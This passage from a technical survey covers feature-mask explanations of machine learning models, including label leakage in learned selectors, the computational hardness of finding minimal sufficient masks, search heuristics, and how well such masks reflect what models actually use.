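These synthetic tests work because the researchers know which features matter. Detecting leakage on real data requires a definition that doesn't depend on that knowledge. Puli and colleagues say that an explanation "encodes" if, given the values of the selected features, knowing that the selector chose them changes the probability of the label. In the coin example, a toss of heads is no evidence about the label, but the selector's choice to keep it shows that the label is yes.

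By this definition, REAL-X can still encode. In a noisy version of the switch example, the label equals a (when s is negative) or b (otherwise) with probability 0.9. Suppose the predictor outputs the exact probability of the label given any subset of features. Given only a, it can't determine whether a is the relevant feature, so it predicts that the label matches a with probability 0.7. When a is relevant, the KL divergence from the full prediction is 0.116 if the mask keeps only a, 0.368 if it keeps nothing, and zero if it keeps both s and a.

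With λ between 0.116 and 0.252, the best mask therefore keeps only a or only b, depending on s, and never shows s. The selector's choice still reveals the sign of s, even though the predictor hasn't learned any code. This leakage happens because the penalty is too high. When λ is below 0.116, adding a second feature lowers the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty, and when a and b disagree, that feature has to be s.

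A budget that is too tight has the same effect. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When REAL-X was limited to one patch, it selected the picture that the colour indicated for every image and left out the colour. In a simulation where one feature similarly determined which others set the label, it did the same on at least 80% of inputs.

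Whether EVAL-X detects encoding depends on how it is used. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can have the best possible EVAL-X score if the score is the average log-probability of the label and the evaluator's probabilities are exact. Accuracy is a less reliable test. In the noisy example, the mask that hides s gives the same 90% accuracy as the full input but lowers the average log-probability from −0.33 to −0.44. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that two simple encoding schemes reached optimal scores on the EVAL-X measures, so a high score alone doesn't rule out encoding.

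Even the log-probability version can rank an explanation that encodes the label above a less informative one that doesn't. On the animal images, EVAL-X gave −0.41 to the explanation that hides the colour and −0.61 to one that always shows the same patch. Puli and colleagues therefore created STRIPE-X, which adds a penalty for any information about the label that the selector's choice of features carries beyond their values. It reversed the order, scoring the two explanations −0.87 and −0.61. For two equally common labels, an explanation that doesn't encode scores at least −0.69, so a lower score on real data indicates encoding. But trained networks estimate both parts of the score, and the experiments multiply the penalty by 20, so a small estimation error can matter.

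The researchers also used STRIPE-X on explanations written by Llama 3, a large language model. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film, followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the film's sentiment and for all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one was right. The explanations scored −2.78, far below the threshold.

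### Leakage with a frozen black box

A frozen model can't learn a code from the selector's masks, because they never change the model's parameters. Freezing therefore prevents the leakage in the table of selectors above, where the predictor learns what a blank means, but not the leakage that comes from too high a penalty.

A fixed replacement value can also keep a switch out of many masks, even when no learning is involved. Suppose the black box applies the noiseless rule exactly, using a if s is negative and b otherwise, and removed features are replaced with zero. Removing s then makes the model use b, because zero isn't negative. When s is positive, keeping b alone is sufficient, so the ideal mask omits s. When s is negative, keeping b alone is still sufficient if a and b are equal, so the ideal mask includes s only if they differ. Only a quarter of the ideal masks therefore include s,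 although all of them are correct for the chosen replacement. If s is instead replaced with a random value that is equally likely to be negative or positive, removing it makes the model use the wrong feature half the time, and the ideal mask includes s whenever a and b differ.

Another objection to a frozen model, from Jethani and colleagues, is that blanked inputs lie outside its training distribution. A selector can learn to exploit the model's odd responses to these inputs, just as a search for a single mask can exploit them.

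### Networks that output their own sufficient subset

If the model is still to be trained, one network can do both jobs. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues call this sufficient subset training. The network has two outputs, a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features with numbers of at least 0.5 form the subset. The network then runs a second time on the masked input. The loss is the sum of three terms:

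- the error of the first prediction, measured against the true label
- λ times the cross-entropy between the masked prediction and the label that the network predicted at first
- ξ times the sum of the feature numbers, an L1 penalty

Here λ weights sufficiency and ξ weights size, so ξ has the role that λ has elsewhere. The researchers fixed λ at 1 and tuned only ξ.

They compared these networks with three methods that search for sufficient subsets of an ordinary network's input features. One of them, Anchors, looks for a few features that keep the prediction the same with high probability when the other features are replaced with sampled values. Each table cell gives the average percentage of the image kept, followed by the percentage of subsets that stayed sufficient under small adversarial changes to the other pixels.

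| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4 / 99.3 | 13.0 / 90.4 | 0.5 / 80.9 |
| Carter and colleagues' search | 2.4 / 98.1 | 0.9 / 84.6 | 0.2 / 77.3 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's gradient search | 40.4 / 97.6 | 60.7 / 92.4 | 79.0 / 90.9 |
| Anchors | 9.0 / 97.5 | 20.9 / 86.5 | 20.3 / 88.9 |

The trained networks took at most about a ten-thousandth of a second per image, while the search by Carter and colleagues took 4 seconds on MNIST and more than 4 minutes on ImageNet. MNIST was the only dataset where the trained networks ranked first on both subset size and sufficiency. On ImageNet, nearly a fifth of their subsets failed the sufficiency test.

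The results for text were also mixed. With BERT's mask token as the replacement, the trained network kept 29% of a film review, and its subsets were sufficient 98% of the time. The search by Carter and colleagues matched that rate with 23% of the review, but it took 15 seconds, while the network took about a thousandth of a second. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the network kept 39% of the words, and 96% of its subsets were sufficient. The search kept 13% of the words, but only 49% of its subsets were sufficient.

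The text subsets found with random replacement were larger, about half the words, perhaps partly because the size penalty was weak. On MNIST, the subsets also settled at half the image when ξ was close to zero, because the feature numbers start near the 0.5 threshold and nothing pushes them down.

Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points on the text tasks, less than on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST, it fell by 1.3 points when the removed features were replaced with zeros.

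These comparisons involve different models, because the searches explained ordinary networks. They show that training can produce a network with small sufficient subsets, but not that it finds smaller subsets than a search would in the same network. Training one network to both choose the mask and make the prediction, with a fixed replacement for removed features, also allows leakage, because the network can learn to predict the label from the pattern of removed features. Its subsets would still pass the sufficiency test, which uses the same network. An evaluator trained separately on random masks, like EVAL-X, could test whether the kept values themselves support the prediction.

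## How hard the smallest mask is to find, and methods that search for it

The most direct way to find an ideal mask is to try every mask. An input with n features has 2ⁿ possible masks, so each extra feature doubles the work. At a million model runs per second, the search would take 13 days for a 40-word review and about 37,000 years for a 60-word review.

Trying masks from smallest to largest helps when the ideal mask is small, because the search can stop at the first sufficient one. A 25-word sentence has only 2,626 masks that keep three words or fewer. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has about 80 million masks that keep three pixels or fewer, and checking them all is slow but possible. If the ideal mask has ten pixels, there are more than 10²² candidates.

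### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which such algorithms can check a proposed solution. SAT, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Checking a choice is quick, but nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one that works. SAT is also NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

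Finding the smallest mask is at least as hard as SAT, because a model can contain a SAT formula. Take any formula with 10 variables, and build a model with 10,010 binary features that outputs 1 in either of two cases:

- the first 10 features, read as true or false, satisfy the formula
- the other 10,000 features are all 1

If every input feature is 1 and removed features are replaced with 0, the original prediction is 1 whatever the formula is. If some choice of values satisfies the formula, a mask can keep the features that are true in that choice and replace the rest with 0, so it needs at most 10 features. If no choice satisfies the formula, the model outputs 1 only when the mask keeps all 10,000 features that are not in the formula.

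Even a rough estimate of the smallest mask's size is therefore enough to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 900 would return at most 9,000 features in the first case and at least 10,000 in the second. A larger second block widens the gap, so for any ε above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a mask within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest unless P = NP. Keeping every feature already comes within a factor of n (unless the smallest mask is empty), so almost no useful guarantee is possible.

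Macdonald and colleagues proved this limit in 2019 for features replaced with random bits. Random bits aren't always 0, so their construction uses several copies of each variable and counts the variable as true only if all its copies are 1. With eight copies set at random, a variable is false 255 times in 256. If the formula above is satisfiable, a mask with at most 80 features preserves the label in at least 96% of draws. If the formula isn't satisfiable, dropping even one of the other 10,000 features lowers that share to 50% or less.

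These limits depend on P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

### How the replacement rule changes the difficulty

With fixed replacement values, checking a mask takes one run of the model. Other replacement rules make even the check hard. If a mask removes 100 binary features and random bits replace them, an exact check must find what share of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible fillings keeps the label. The class PP consists of questions about whether more than half of all outcomes have some property. NP^PP contains the problems whose solutions one could check efficiently given a device that instantly answers PP questions.

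Macdonald and colleagues prove that deciding whether any mask of at most k features preserves the label with probability δ is NP^PP-complete for every δ in [0.5, 1). In practice, sampling can estimate the share of fillings that keep the label for a given mask. A few dozen samples are enough to tell 96% from 50% in the construction above, but choosing the mask remains hard.

If a mask must keep the label the same for every possible filling, the problem is to decide whether such a mask exists. Problems of this form, "there is a choice such that every response works", make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, which researchers also believe is harder than NP.

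Macdonald and colleagues' theorem is about logic circuits, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues extend the results to ReLU networks with discrete or continuous inputs. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise.

| Replacement for removed features | Finding the smallest mask | Factor that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee |
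|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | NP-complete | n^(1−ε) |
| Random draws | NP^PP-hard | n^(1−ε) |
| Every filling within a region | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | n^(1/2−ε) |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these factors. The main theorem and the individual lemmas give n^(1−ε) for fixed values and random draws, but the appendix restates both as n^(1/2−ε). The stronger factor, n^(1−ε), is correct, although the paper's proof for fixed values has a gap. That proof starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, which is a group of points that all connect to each other. The points in the clique correspond to the features the mask removes, and the remaining points correspond to the features it keeps. Approximating the largest clique is very hard, but a standard algorithm finds a set of remaining points at most twice as large as the smallest possible. The difficulty of approximating the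 clique therefore doesn't imply that the smallest mask is hard to approximate. The model with 10,010 features gives a proof of the n^(1−ε) limit that doesn't use cliques.

For simpler models, whether the problem is hard can depend on the replacement rule. It is easy for a single decision tree with fixed replacement values. An algorithm can go through the leaves with the original label, skip any that no mixture of original and replacement values can reach, and list the features whose original values are needed to reach each of the others. The shortest list is an ideal mask.

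When the label must stay the same however the masked features are filled in, finding the smallest mask for a decision tree is NP-hard, but finding a subset-minimal one takes polynomial time. When random draws fill in the masked features, even finding a subset-minimal mask is NP-hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews these earlier results and adds new ones for larger models.

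### Greedy deletion

Many methods look for a subset-minimal mask because it is often easier to find than an ideal one. The simplest, greedy deletion, starts with every feature, drops each in turn, and puts it back if the prediction changes. One pass over n features takes n tests.

The mask the search finds depends on the order in which it tries to remove features. For example, let f = (z1 AND z2) OR z3, with input (1, 1, 1) and replacement value 0. If the search removes feature 3 first, the label stays the same, but features 1 and 2 are then both necessary, so the search ends at {1,2}. That mask is subset-minimal, though {3} is smaller. The search finds {3} if it removes feature 1 first.

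Greedy deletion is guaranteed to give a subset-minimal mask if sufficiency is monotone, meaning that keeping more features never makes a sufficient mask insufficient. One pass is enough, because a feature that was necessary in a larger mask remains necessary after others are removed. Removing any single feature from the final mask therefore makes it insufficient. Removing several must do so too, since otherwise restoring all but one of them would give a sufficient mask with only one feature missing.

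Sufficiency is monotone when the label must stay the same under every filling, because keeping more features only rules out fillings. It may not be monotone with a fixed replacement. Suppose that, for the earlier review "good, not dull", the classifier labels only the full review and "good" alone as positive. Dropping any one word from the full review changes the label, so greedy deletion keeps all three words, although "good" is enough.

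Replacing features with random draws can also break monotonicity. Let f = z1 OR (NOT z2), with input (1, 1), and replace each feature outside the mask with a fair coin toss. With an empty mask, the label stays the same 75% of the time. Keeping feature 2 lowers this to 50%, because it rules out the draws in which z2 is 0, all of which preserve the label.

Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that averaging over all inputs removes this problem. Their measure is the chance that two random inputs with the same values for the kept features also have the same label. In the example, this chance rises from 62.5% for the empty mask to 75% when the mask keeps feature 2. Keeping more features sorts the inputs into finer groups, and splitting a group can't lower the average chance that two members share a label.

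Greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set for a whole dataset in polynomial time, for any model that runs in polynomial time. If the features are also independent, adding features greedily gives a set within a constant factor of the smallest for a fixed dataset. For single predictions of neural networks or tree ensembles, finding either kind of set is NP-hard, even when the values that replace masked features come from a finite dataset. The easier, whole-dataset version is closer to ordinary feature selection because it produces one list of features for all inputs.

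### Backward selection with scores

Carter and colleagues use the model's score to choose the order of deletion. To find one sufficient subset, their procedure works as follows:

1. Start with all the features.
2. Try removing each remaining feature, and remove the one whose absence leaves the highest score.
3. Repeat until no features remain, and record the order of removal.
4. Starting from an empty input, restore features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold.

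Deletion continues after the score first drops below the threshold, because the score may recover. In the "good, not dull" example, the procedure might remove "dull", which breaks sufficiency, and then "not", which restores it. It would then return "good" instead of the whole review.

The method guarantees only that no single feature can be removed from the result, and that the result is the smallest sufficient subset on the deletion path. The path covers n + 1 of the 2ⁿ masks, so a smaller sufficient subset may exist off the path, even within the one returned.

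The procedure also favours subsets with higher scores over smaller subsets that still meet the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, features 1 and 2 together score 0.95, feature 3 alone scores 0.90, and all three together score 0.95. The procedure removes feature 3 first, because doing so doesn't lower the score, and returns {1,2}. When it masks those two features and searches again, it finds {3}. A user who wants the smallest subset should therefore compare all the subsets the procedure returns instead of taking the first.

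For some models, the first subset is the smallest possible. If the score is an increasing function of a weighted sum, the procedure keeps the features with the largest contributions, so no smaller subset can reach the threshold.

Finding one subset of an input with n features takes n(n + 1)/2 model runs, or 307,720 for a 784-pixel image of a digit. A graphics processor can test all the candidates for each removal at once, so the search takes 784 rounds. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph would need about 1.26 billion runs, and Bassan and colleagues note that such methods often shrink the input first to make the search feasible.

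### Solvers and verified search

A neural network verifier can prove that a label stays the same under every filling, which running the model on samples can't do. This program either proves that no input in a given region changes the label or finds one that does. If we fix which ReLU units are active, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can search the region efficiently. But h units have up to 2ʰ patterns of activity, and verification is itself NP-hard.

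Greedy deletion can use a verifier instead of a model run to check each deletion. It needs n queries for n features and gives a subset-minimal mask, because this kind of sufficiency is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. Finding the smallest mask can take up to 2ⁿ queries, which *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* describes as infeasible for ordinary networks even on toy examples.

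A solver can test fewer masks by using each failed mask to rule out others. In f = (z1 AND z2) OR z3, freeing features 1 and 3 can change the label, so every sufficient mask must keep at least one of them. Likewise, it must keep at least one of features 2 and 3. The smallest set that meets both requirements is {3}, and one more query confirms that it is sufficient. However, the number of requirements can grow exponentially with the number of features.

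The additive models in that 2026 paper avoid the exponential search. Such a model applies a small network to each feature and adds up the results, so each feature's effect is independent of the others. The best strategy is therefore always to free the features with the smallest effects first. Suppose the total can fall by 3 without changing the label, and that freeing each of four features can lower it by at most 3, 1, 1 and 1. Freeing the first can lower the total by the full 3, so the other three must stay in the mask, whereas freeing those three leaves only the first.

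The paper's algorithm uses a verifier on each small network to bound how far its output can fall, and tightens the bounds until it can rank the features. It then finds the cut-off point by binary search, which takes about five queries to the full model for 30 features. The table compares the algorithm with greedy deletion on three tabular datasets, and each cell gives the average number of features kept and the average time.

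| Method | Breast Cancer | Credit | FICO HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and binary search | 4.0 / 36 s | 3.8 / 133 s | 5.6 / 318 s |
| Greedy deletion in the order listed | 16.6 / 635 s | 12.4 / 474 s | 15.6 / 146 s |
| Greedy deletion ordered by sensitivity | 16.3 / 637 s | 3.8 / 408 s | 9.5 / 250 s |

The new algorithm was much faster on two datasets but slower on FICO HELOC, where ranking the features took longer. Its masks are the smallest possible, so the other rows show how many unnecessary features greedy deletion kept. Greedy deletion kept four times as many features as necessary on the breast cancer data, but almost the minimum on the credit data when it used a good feature order.

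The paper also tested whether sampling could replace verification. With 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each query, the search took 5 to 7 seconds on the credit and HELOC data and returned smaller masks. But only 31% and 25% of those masks were sufficient, because the samples missed narrow dips in the model's output.

### Search compared with learned masks

Bassan and colleagues' 2025 comparison included two methods that explain the same frozen networks: Carter and colleagues' backward selection, and Fong and Vedaldi's relaxed masks, which are learned by gradient descent. The table gives the average time per image.

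| Network | Backward selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 4 s | 1 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 195 s | 15 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 262 s | 267 s |

Gradient descent was faster on the two smaller datasets but not on ImageNet, and its masks were 17 to 500 times larger. This method favours smooth, coarse regions and doesn't penalise the number of features kept, so the gap doesn't apply to learned masks in general. Hard concrete gates, which do penalise that number, matched the exact optimum for a third of the short sentences that De Cao and colleagues tested.

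The running time of a search can also be unpredictable. When BERT classified film reviews, Anchors hit a ten-minute limit for 20% of inputs, while backward selection always finished. The subsets Anchors found contained only about 1% of each review, but only 40% of those subsets preserved the label when the mask token replaced the other words.

### How many queries any method needs

Computation is one limit, and information is another. *The Query Channel* treats each model run as a message that carries a limited amount of information about which features matter. If k of the n features matter and one run gives at most C bits, then reliably identifying those k features takes more than roughly

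(k/C)·log₂(n/k)

runs. If each run gives one bit, finding 10 important pixels among 784 takes at least 63 runs. With too few runs for the amount of information required, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, however cleverly the method chooses its masks or analyses the answers.

The paper's test of resolution used a photograph of an astronaut and a simple artificial model that added up the brightness of the face. With 300 runs, linear regression located the face well when the image had far fewer than 150 regions. Accuracy fell quickly with more regions and collapsed at around 300. Dividing an image more finely can therefore make an explanation worse unless the number of runs also rises.

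The formula assumes that the output is a sum of separate effects plus Gaussian noise, as in popular methods that fit a linear approximation to the model. It doesn't directly cover sufficient masks, because features can interact and several masks may be sufficient.

Finding the smallest of these masks is far harder in the worst case. Suppose a model with 20 features outputs 1 if at least 11 of them are kept, or if the kept features are exactly the ten on a secret list. There are 184,756 possible lists, and testing a wrong one rules out only that list, so a method that can only query the model may have to try nearly all of them. This would be true even if P = NP, because the method lacks information about the list. Greedy deletion, however, needs only 20 runs of the model to find a mask with at most 11 features, which is within one feature of the minimum.

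### What the theorems imply for trained networks

The complexity theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that works for every network. The proofs use networks containing logical formulas chosen to be difficult, and training on photographs or reviews may rarely produce similar networks. Bassan and colleagues say that their theorems don't directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods. Greedy deletion's near-perfect result on the credit data shows that a simple search can do well, though that result was for an additive model, which is much easier than an ordinary network.

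No theorem shows that the smallest sufficient mask is easy to find for ordinary trained networks, either. The theorems also don't predict how large that mask will be for a given input or show that a particular mask isn't the smallest. One can still prove that a mask is the smallest by ruling out every smaller one. If a search finds three sufficient words in a 25-word sentence and the replacement values are fixed, this takes at most 326 more model runs. For ten sufficient pixels out of 784, it would take more than 10²⁰ runs, so unless the model has a special structure, one can usually claim only that the mask is the smallest found.

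## What a minimal mask shows about the model

If a search has found an ideal mask and a full check has ruled out every smaller one, we know that the kept features are enough for the original output under the chosen replacement, and that no smaller set is enough. Both facts are about how the model responds to masked inputs. Even a correct mask may therefore differ from the set of features the model used on the original input, which is what most people want to know and take the mask to show.

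### Hindsight bias

De Cao and colleagues use a counting task to show the problem. The input is a sequence of up to ten digits and a query naming two digits, such as 8 and 1. A small network has to decide whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s, and it was right on more than 99% of test cases.

The sequence 8 1 8 3 8 1 8 5 0 2 has four 8s and two 1s. If removed digits count as neither, keeping a single 8 is enough for a "yes", because one 8 is more than no 1s. Exact search returned one digit for every sequence in the experiment. But a network that answered "yes" whenever the sequence contained an 8 would be wrong on many sequences with more 1s than 8s. To be right almost every time, the network has to count both 8s and 1s.

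De Cao and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. The search can discard nine digits only because it reruns the model and compares each answer with its original answer, which the model computed from all ten digits.

The problem remains under a stricter kind of sufficiency, which requires the answer to stay the same whatever digits fill the removed positions. The ideal mask for this sequence then keeps seven digits: all four 8s and three of the digits that are neither 8 nor 1. Even if the three removed positions all become 1s, there are still more 8s. This mask leaves out both of the 1s that the network counted and includes three digits that don't affect the count.

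The same bias appears in a real model. De Cao and colleagues used a version of BERT that answers questions by marking a span of text in a passage. The passage said where two football teams had practised and stayed, and the question asked where the Broncos practised. The smallest sufficient set contained only the answer, "Stanford University", and none of the question. When that span is the only text left, the model has almost nothing else to mark. The mask therefore keeps the answer but doesn't show why the model marked it rather than "San Jose State" or "Santa Clara Marriott".

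### Masks predicted from hidden layers

Their remedy, DiffMask, limits the information available for choosing the mask. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word or digit. DiffMask trains a small extra network for each layer, which looks at these states and votes to keep (1) or drop (0) each position i. The mask at depth ℓ multiplies the votes up to that layer:

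m_i = v_i(0) · v_i(1) · … · v_i(ℓ)

A single vote to drop a feature is therefore enough to remove it. The same set of voting networks is used for every input in the dataset and is trained with the Lagrangian objective described earlier.

The counting network shows why this helps. Its first layer combines the query with each digit separately, and a recurrent layer then processes the results in order. Before the first layer, DiffMask keeps every digit, because a digit's vector doesn't yet show whether the digit is in the query. After the first layer, it keeps all the 8s and 1s and drops the rest. It can't keep just one 8, because all the 8s have identical states at that point. It can't drop the 1s either, because the same rule has to work for sequences where 1s outnumber 8s.

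To test this result, De Cao and colleagues needed to know how the network worked. They limited each hidden state after the first layer to two dimensions so that they could plot it. A straight line separated the states of digits named in the query from all the others. They concluded that the first layer picks out the queried digits and the recurrent layer counts them, so a correct explanation should divide the credit equally among the states of all the 8s and 1s.

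They measured each method's distance from this answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.69. DiffMask scored 0.00, exact erasure and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.27, and two other methods scored 0.18 and 0.24. For scale, giving all the credit to one of two equally important states would score 0.22. These figures are for hidden states. For the input digits, they offer only a worked example and a statement that the pattern held across the test set.

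The question-answering model has no known correct mask to check against. DiffMask could drop "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 of the 24 layers. Averaged over all layers, it kept the words of the question, the word for practising in both sentences, and every place that could have been the answer. When it predicted masks from the higher layers, it dropped more than 95% of the words, and the model's prediction stayed the same over 90% of the time. The mask therefore depends heavily on which layers it is predicted from. Late hidden states may already contain the answer, so a mask predicted from them can have the same hindsight bias as a search.

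The remedy also depends on assumptions about the voting networks. A small network may learn from a hidden state that a word is dispensable even though the model doesn't use that information, or it may fail to extract information that the hidden state contains. The shared training matters too, since masks fitted to the football question alone resembled the masks that erasure produces. And the method needs the model's hidden states, so it can't explain a model that only returns outputs.

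### Subsets that look too small

Many sufficient subsets are so small that people can't make sense of them. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model read a passage about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the passage was left intact and the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

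They ran this procedure on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about a picture, and deciding how one sentence relates to another. They shortened only the question in the first two tasks and only the second sentence in the third. For each task, they then showed people the original and shortened versions of 200 inputs that the model had classified correctly.

| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, full input | Human accuracy, shortened input |
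|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | 2.3 | 81% | 32% |
| Picture questions | 2.3 | 76% | 41% |
| Sentence pairs where the second follows from the first | 1.5 (all pairs) | 76% | 28% |

The accuracy figures for passage questions are F1 scores. People also had little preference between these fragments and equally short ones made by deleting words at random.

A mask that keeps only "did" from a question may be a bad explanation, because the model's response to that fragment may not show how it handled the full question. Alternatively, the mask may reveal a real flaw in the model. Feng and colleagues mostly take the second view and blame overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to have low confidence on fragments.

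To test this, they fine-tuned each model to be less certain on its own shortened inputs. Accuracy on full inputs barely changed, but the average length of shortened questions about passages grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and human accuracy on them rose from 32% to 52%. One question that had been shortened to "Did" was now shortened to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this effect.

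This result supports both readings. The overconfidence was real, since training could reduce it. But the size of the smallest subset more than doubled while accuracy on full questions stayed about the same, so a tiny subset is weak evidence about how a model processes a full question. (Fine-tuning may have changed that processing too, in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.)

The evidence that a minimal mask shows something true about the model is stronger for images. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* used backward selection to cut each CIFAR-10 photograph to 5% of its pixels. One type of network classified 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, while people classified 19% correctly. The network's accuracy was 95.2% on full images and 10% on images that kept a random 5% of pixels. On ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence.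 These pixels were mostly the plate's outline and the table in an image of a pizza, and sky in an image of a traffic light.

New networks trained on only the 5% subsets classified the matching subsets of test images with 95.0% accuracy. This is the paper's evidence that the patterns are real regularities, but leakage could also explain the result. The original network helped choose the pixels in the test images, so their positions could reveal its answer. Scoring the subsets with a network trained on random masks would help distinguish the two explanations.

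Other results in the paper don't depend on retraining. Subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them and should have needed more pixels to reach the same threshold. Averaging several networks raised both accuracy and subset size. Subset size therefore gives some information about how the network behaves on full images.

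Small subsets can also be specific to one model. A second network of the same type, trained from a different random start, was only 26% accurate on the first network's 5% subsets. With text, however, Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened sentence pairs to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction for 81% of them. Earlier work had found that models can often guess the relation in this dataset from the second sentence alone, so both models may have learned the same shortcut.

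Both readings can be right. A meaningless subset shows that the model will make a confident prediction from almost nothing, which matters to anyone who relies on its confidence. But the counting task shows that the model can make the same prediction for a different reason when it sees the full input.

### How many minimal subsets an image has

One input can have many ideal masks, which is another reason not to read a single mask as "the features the model used." In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens for real images. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7-by-7 grid and looked for subset-minimal sets of patches, counting a set as sufficient if an image classifier kept at least 90% of its original confidence when the other patches were blacked out. The search extended 15 candidate sets in parallel, one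 patch at a time. For 80% of the images, it found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image.

The paper reports an average of 1.87 such sets per image when no two sets may share a patch, and 4.51 when any two may share one. It also reports that 79% of images had only one set under the first rule and 59% under the second, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. With one shared patch allowed, 90% of images had between one and five sets, so the other 10% would need about 30 each to bring the average to 4.51, but the search kept at most 15. The safest conclusion is that a substantial minority of images have several clearly different minimal subsets, while for most images this search found only one.

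These counts are also lower bounds. Under the no-sharing rule, the average was 1.72 when the search kept three candidates and 1.87 when it kept 15. A finer grid could reveal more alternatives, and the rules exclude sets that overlap by two patches or more.

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether seeing alternative minimal subsets helps people predict a classifier's behavior. Sixty students, in three groups, saw two partly covered versions of an image and predicted which one the classifier would score higher. One group saw a diagram of up to three minimal subsets, with the classifier's remaining confidence after further patches were removed. This group averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, while the groups with ordinary heat maps averaged 5.4 and 5.3, close to guessing. The diagram had an advantage because it showed the classifier's scores for partly covered images, and the questions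 were about such scores. Students who saw only the minimal subsets did significantly worse than those who saw the full diagram.

### Necessity

The features a mask keeps can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, because another subset may also be sufficient. Several researchers therefore also require the mask to be necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* defines a set of features as necessary if removing it, while keeping all other features, brings the average prediction to within ε of the prediction with all features removed. A simpler definition requires only that removing the set changes the label.

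The difference is clearest in two small models with input (1, 1) and replacement value 0.

| Model | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest necessary sets | Smallest sets that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 OR z2 | {1} and {2} | {1,2} | {1,2} |
| z1 AND z2 | {1,2} | {1} and {2} | {1,2} |

In the OR model, keeping only feature 1 preserves the output, but so does removing only feature 1, because feature 2 is still there. The output changes to 0 only if both are removed. In the AND model, removing either feature changes the output to 0, so preserving the output requires keeping both.

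The combined answer in the last column is {1,2} for both models, so it doesn't distinguish the OR model, where either feature is enough, from the AND model, which needs both. Reporting the sufficient and necessary sets separately does distinguish them. So does the collection of separate subsets that Carter and colleagues compute, which contains {1} and {2} for the OR model and only {1,2} for the AND model. They prove that masking all the subsets at once changes the decision, so together the subsets are necessary, though a smaller necessary set may exist.

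Requiring the mask to be necessary as well as sufficient still doesn't recover the features that the model used. In the sequence with four 8s and two 1s, any two of the 8s form a smallest mask that meets both requirements. Keeping only those two gives two 8s against no 1s, and removing them leaves two of each, which changes the answer to "no". The network counted all six digits, but the mask contains only two of them. Such a mask never includes a 1, because removing a 1 only increases the lead of the 8s.

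### Methods that combine the two

The 2024 paper on sufficient and necessary explanations looks for a set S with at most τ features that minimises

α·|f(x) − f(S kept)| + (1 − α)·|f(S removed) − f(all removed)|

Every f term except f(x) is an average over the replacement values. The first term measures sufficiency, the second measures necessity, and α sets the balance between them. If the minimum is v, the sufficiency gap is at most v/α and the necessity gap is at most v/(1 − α). With v = 0.05 and α = 0.5, both gaps are at most 0.1. With the same v and α = 0.9, the necessity gap could be as large as 0.5, so a low total doesn't guarantee that a set meets both requirements well.

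The method's most practical result comes from explaining a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans the paper shows, the sufficient masks marked one or two bleeds but never all of them, while the necessary masks covered at least part of every bleed. A doctor who took the sufficient mask as a map of what the network had found could therefore overlook another bleed. In one scan, masking all the bleeds lowered the network's output to about 0.64, its output for an average image. That meets the paper's definition of necessity, but with a cut-off at 0.5 the label would not have changed.

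A classifier that detects smiles gave a similar result. The sufficient mask covered only the mouth. When the researchers kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth to match, the new face still smiled. The necessary mask also included the dimples and eyes, and when the researchers removed and regenerated all of these areas, half of the new faces had no smile. On both kinds of image, standard scoring methods often found sufficient sets but not necessary ones.

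*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023) uses gradient descent to find compact, sufficient and "comprehensive" masks for text. "Comprehensive" means that the words outside the mask should no longer support the prediction, which is close to necessity.

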